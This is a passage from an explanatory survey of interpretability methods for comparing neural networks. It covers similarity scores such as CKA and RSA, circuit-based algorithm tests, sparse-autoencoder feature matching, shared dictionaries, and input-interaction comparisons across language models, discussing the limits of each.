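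*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested whether this matters in trained networks. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, some with an added clustering loss. This loss is low when units that prefer the same digit respond alike across images and units that prefer different digits do not, so it pushes the units into ten groups, one for each digit. The table compares 20 ordinary and 20 clustered networks. Its first four rows give similarity to ordinary networks.

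| Measure | Ordinary | Clustered | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 | No |
| Arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% | Yes |

The fourth row treats each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the images. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances between points in one network can match those in another. The organisation of the units had clearly changed, but the three standard scores fell noticeably only when the researchers made the clustering loss five times as strong, and even then CKA was 0.94.

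The evidence on robustness is weaker. The difference was significant when averaged over the three strongest levels of blur but not at any single level. The clustered networks were also slightly less accurate on clean images (98.3% against 98.6%), so the two groups did not compute quite the same function. Because the loss both sharpened the units' responses and changed their connections, we can't tell from the experiment which change made the networks less robust.

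The researchers agree with the objection that RSA, CKA and Procrustes were never meant to show that two networks have the same internal mechanism, and they present their result as a warning about which conclusions these scores can support. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked their alternative against known differences between circuits. They also found that in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons got near-perfect scores when compared with the whole population. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what most of the neurons do.

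### Testing for the same algorithm

A more direct approach is to ask whether two networks use the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test, called Congruity, that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. It relies on knowing each model's circuit, the components it needs for the task:

1. Alter components outside the circuit to produce two variants of each model. These should still use the same algorithm as the original.
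2. Check whether one variant of the first model is at least as close to the other variant as it is to a variant of the second model. The distance is the error of linear maps between their representations, in both directions.
3. Repeat the check from the second model's side, and count how many of the two checks succeed.
4. Repeat the whole procedure many times, average the count, and compute 1 − |average − 1|.

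If the two models are easy to tell apart, both checks succeed every time, so the average is 2 and the score is 0. If they are indistinguishable, each check succeeds about half the time, so the average and the score are both 1. However, the average is also 1 if one check always succeeds and the other always fails. This could happen if one model's variants were nearly identical to each other and lay in the middle of the other model's widely scattered variants.

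The researchers first tried the method on transformers that they had programmed by hand to decide whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Four programs sorted the numbers and two counted duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method could therefore distinguish algorithms that gave almost the same answers.

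They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the circuit studies, but the families differ in their training data and design, which could lower the score between them even if they used the same algorithm.

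The paper also proves that if the best linear maps between two networks have a large error, the networks' interpretations must differ, provided that small changes to a circuit cause only small changes in its representation. A small error shows that the interpretations are close only if the networks that implement any one interpretation are much alike. Critics of mechanistic interpretability point out that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm several circuits. The paper addresses this by comparing whole sets of variants, but this still requires a limit on how researchers may match algorithms to networks. Without one, almost any network would count as an implementation of almost any algorithm, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

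### Matching sparse features

Another approach breaks each layer into smaller parts before comparing networks. The sparse autoencoders from the previous section do this by reconstructing each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, in a learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, so researchers could test whether two models have the same concepts and use them in the same way.

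Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two language models on the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then used SVCCA and RSA to test whether paired features had similar geometric relations. Each row of the matrices they compared was a feature's direction instead of the response to an input. Using random pairings as a baseline, they found high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models. But they kept only feature pairs that shared a keyword among their five most activating tokens and removed those that responded mainly to things like punctuation. This filtering raised the scores considerably, so the result applies to the features that were easiest to match.

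Failure to find a match is also hard to interpret, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Deleting the unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

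Together, the unstable features covered similar regions of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Suppose one run covers a three-dimensional region with features along x, y and z, and another covers the same region with features along (2x + 2y − z)/3, (2x − y + 2z)/3 and (−x + 2y + 2z)/3. No feature in one run matches a feature in the other, because the highest cosine between them is 0.67.

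The amount of training data also affects which features a dictionary learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. Only 2% of features met a strict matching rule at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Yet even the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well even when most of their features don't match, so any comparison between models needs a baseline from repeated runs on the same model.

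### One dictionary for several models

Training one dictionary for all the models avoids having to match their features afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) gave each of four language models its own encoder and decoder around a common set of features. In half of the training steps, the features were selected by a vote across the models, and in the other half, one randomly chosen model's selection was used for all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. The activations of its features were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of features that were trained separately and then matched.

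The training may itself create the agreement it is meant to detect, because selecting features jointly forces the models to activate the same ones. Ognev and colleagues therefore also tested selecting features separately for each model, and their method still gave higher correlations than the alternatives. But training had also optimized each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activations, so the result shows only that a common dictionary is possible, which is all Ognev and colleagues claim. It does not show that the models would have arrived at one separately.

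They also report that, in all twelve directions between the four models, features taken from one model reconstructed another's activations better than the best affine map did. The comparison favours this nonlinear map, which makes the result less notable. The target model helped to choose the active features and its own activations set the overall scale, whereas the affine map had neither advantage.

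*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for an autoencoder that was not told which model its input came from. For the same text, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 when measured as the number shared divided by the number active in either. The overlap was just as high for a model absent from the autoencoder's training. Here, too, part of the agreement may come from the adapters, which had already converted each model's activations into a common space.

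A perfect match between two models' features would be a match between their activations. It would show that the models detect the same things, but their later weights could use those features differently.

### Interactions between input variables

Quanshi Zhang, whose group developed k-order consistency, has since worked on a way to compare networks without using their hidden layers. In Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, the basic unit of comparison is an interaction. This is the same kind of joint effect as in the section on k-order consistency, but it can involve more than two parts of the input. Let v(T) be a network's output when only the words in set T are visible and a neutral value replaces the rest. The AND interaction of a set of words S is

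I(S) = Σ over all T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of words in S. For two words, this is the earlier formula with no other words visible:

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

Suppose a network scores how positive a review is. It gives 0 when both words of "not good" are hidden, 2 for "good" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone and −3 for the whole phrase. The interaction between the words is −3 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −4.5, which captures the reversal of meaning that neither word causes alone. Adding this interaction to the separate effects of the two words, 2 and −0.5, gives the full output of −3. For longer inputs, the effects of all the sets of visible words also add up exactly to the output.

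Comparing interactions requires no map between layers, because a set such as {not, good} refers to parts of the input and means the same thing for every network. Researchers only have to check whether the set has a large effect of the same sign in both networks. The networks can differ in width and depth, and inserting Q and Q⁻¹ between two layers would not change any interaction.

The description isn't unique, however. Suppose a network gives a review a negativity score of 1 if it contains "boring", "disappointing" or both, and 0 otherwise. AND interactions describe this with three effects, 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. A single OR interaction, with an effect of 1 when at least one of the words is visible, describes it just as well. Chen and colleagues allow both types and originally looked for the description with the smallest total effect. But when they ran this search twice from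 different starting settings on the same BERT model and sentence, only 21% of the strongest interactions were the same.

They therefore analysed several networks together and minimised

Σ over S of [largest |I(S)| in any network] + α · Σ over S and networks of |I(S)|,

for both types of interaction. The first term makes sharing cheap. With two networks, an effect of 1 on the same set in both adds 1 to this term, while effects of 1 on two different sets add 2. The method found more shared interactions than the earlier search, both between two sizes of BERT and between image networks with different architectures.

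Like a shared dictionary, this method can be criticised for favouring agreement. However, it is limited to descriptions that closely fit each network's outputs, so it cannot make two networks that respond very differently look the same. It is still unclear how much agreement the method can create. Running it on a trained and an untrained network would give a useful baseline.

The networks were more likely to share interactions between a few words than interactions between many. Chen and colleagues suggest that simple patterns are more reliable, but measurement noise could also explain the difference. If each output has independent noise of variance σ², the noise in an interaction between k words has variance 2^k σ², which is 4σ² for two words and 1,024σ² for ten.

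### Shared interactions in language models

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, extended the comparison to a wider range of open language models. They chose ten words from each prompt and measured interactions that affected the prediction of a single next word. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61 to 77% of the prediction score, with high values even between models from different developers. The share was lower for older models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B.

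These percentages depend on letting positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose two models share an effect of 2, and one also has unshared effects of 5 and −4.5. The unshared effects add up to only 0.5, so the shared effect counts as 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, of the total. If signs are ignored, it makes up just 17%. In the experiments, a prediction had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones. Lou and colleagues regard effects that cancel as noise, but they cancel only for the full prompt, and hiding a few words could make them affect the prediction.

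Lou and colleagues also chose a target next word that both models considered likely, which favours agreement. They acknowledge that they did not test very large models or answers longer than one token. The number of masked prompts doubles with every extra word, from 1,024 for ten words to more than a million for twenty.

It is also disputable whether interactions describe computation at all. Any function of ten words, even a random one, can be written exactly as a sum of interactions, so being able to write a network's output this way is not evidence that the network computes it this way. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, reply that surprisingly few interactions are enough to describe a trained network. With ten input variables there are 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions, but on average about 10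 to 79 had a substantial effect, depending on the model. The strongest 100 reproduced the outputs for all the masked inputs with an R² of 0.997. Zhang and colleagues also argue that interactions belong to the network as a whole, so there is no reason to look for them in particular neurons or circuits.

Interactions give a short, useful description of a network's outputs, but not of how it computes them. The proof that interactions should be few relies on how the average output changes as more of the input becomes visible, and makes no assumptions about the layers in between. Two programs that recognise permutations perfectly, one by sorting and one by counting, would have exactly the same interactions. In the terms of the first section, shared interactions are a detailed measure of functional similarity, and cannot distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answer.
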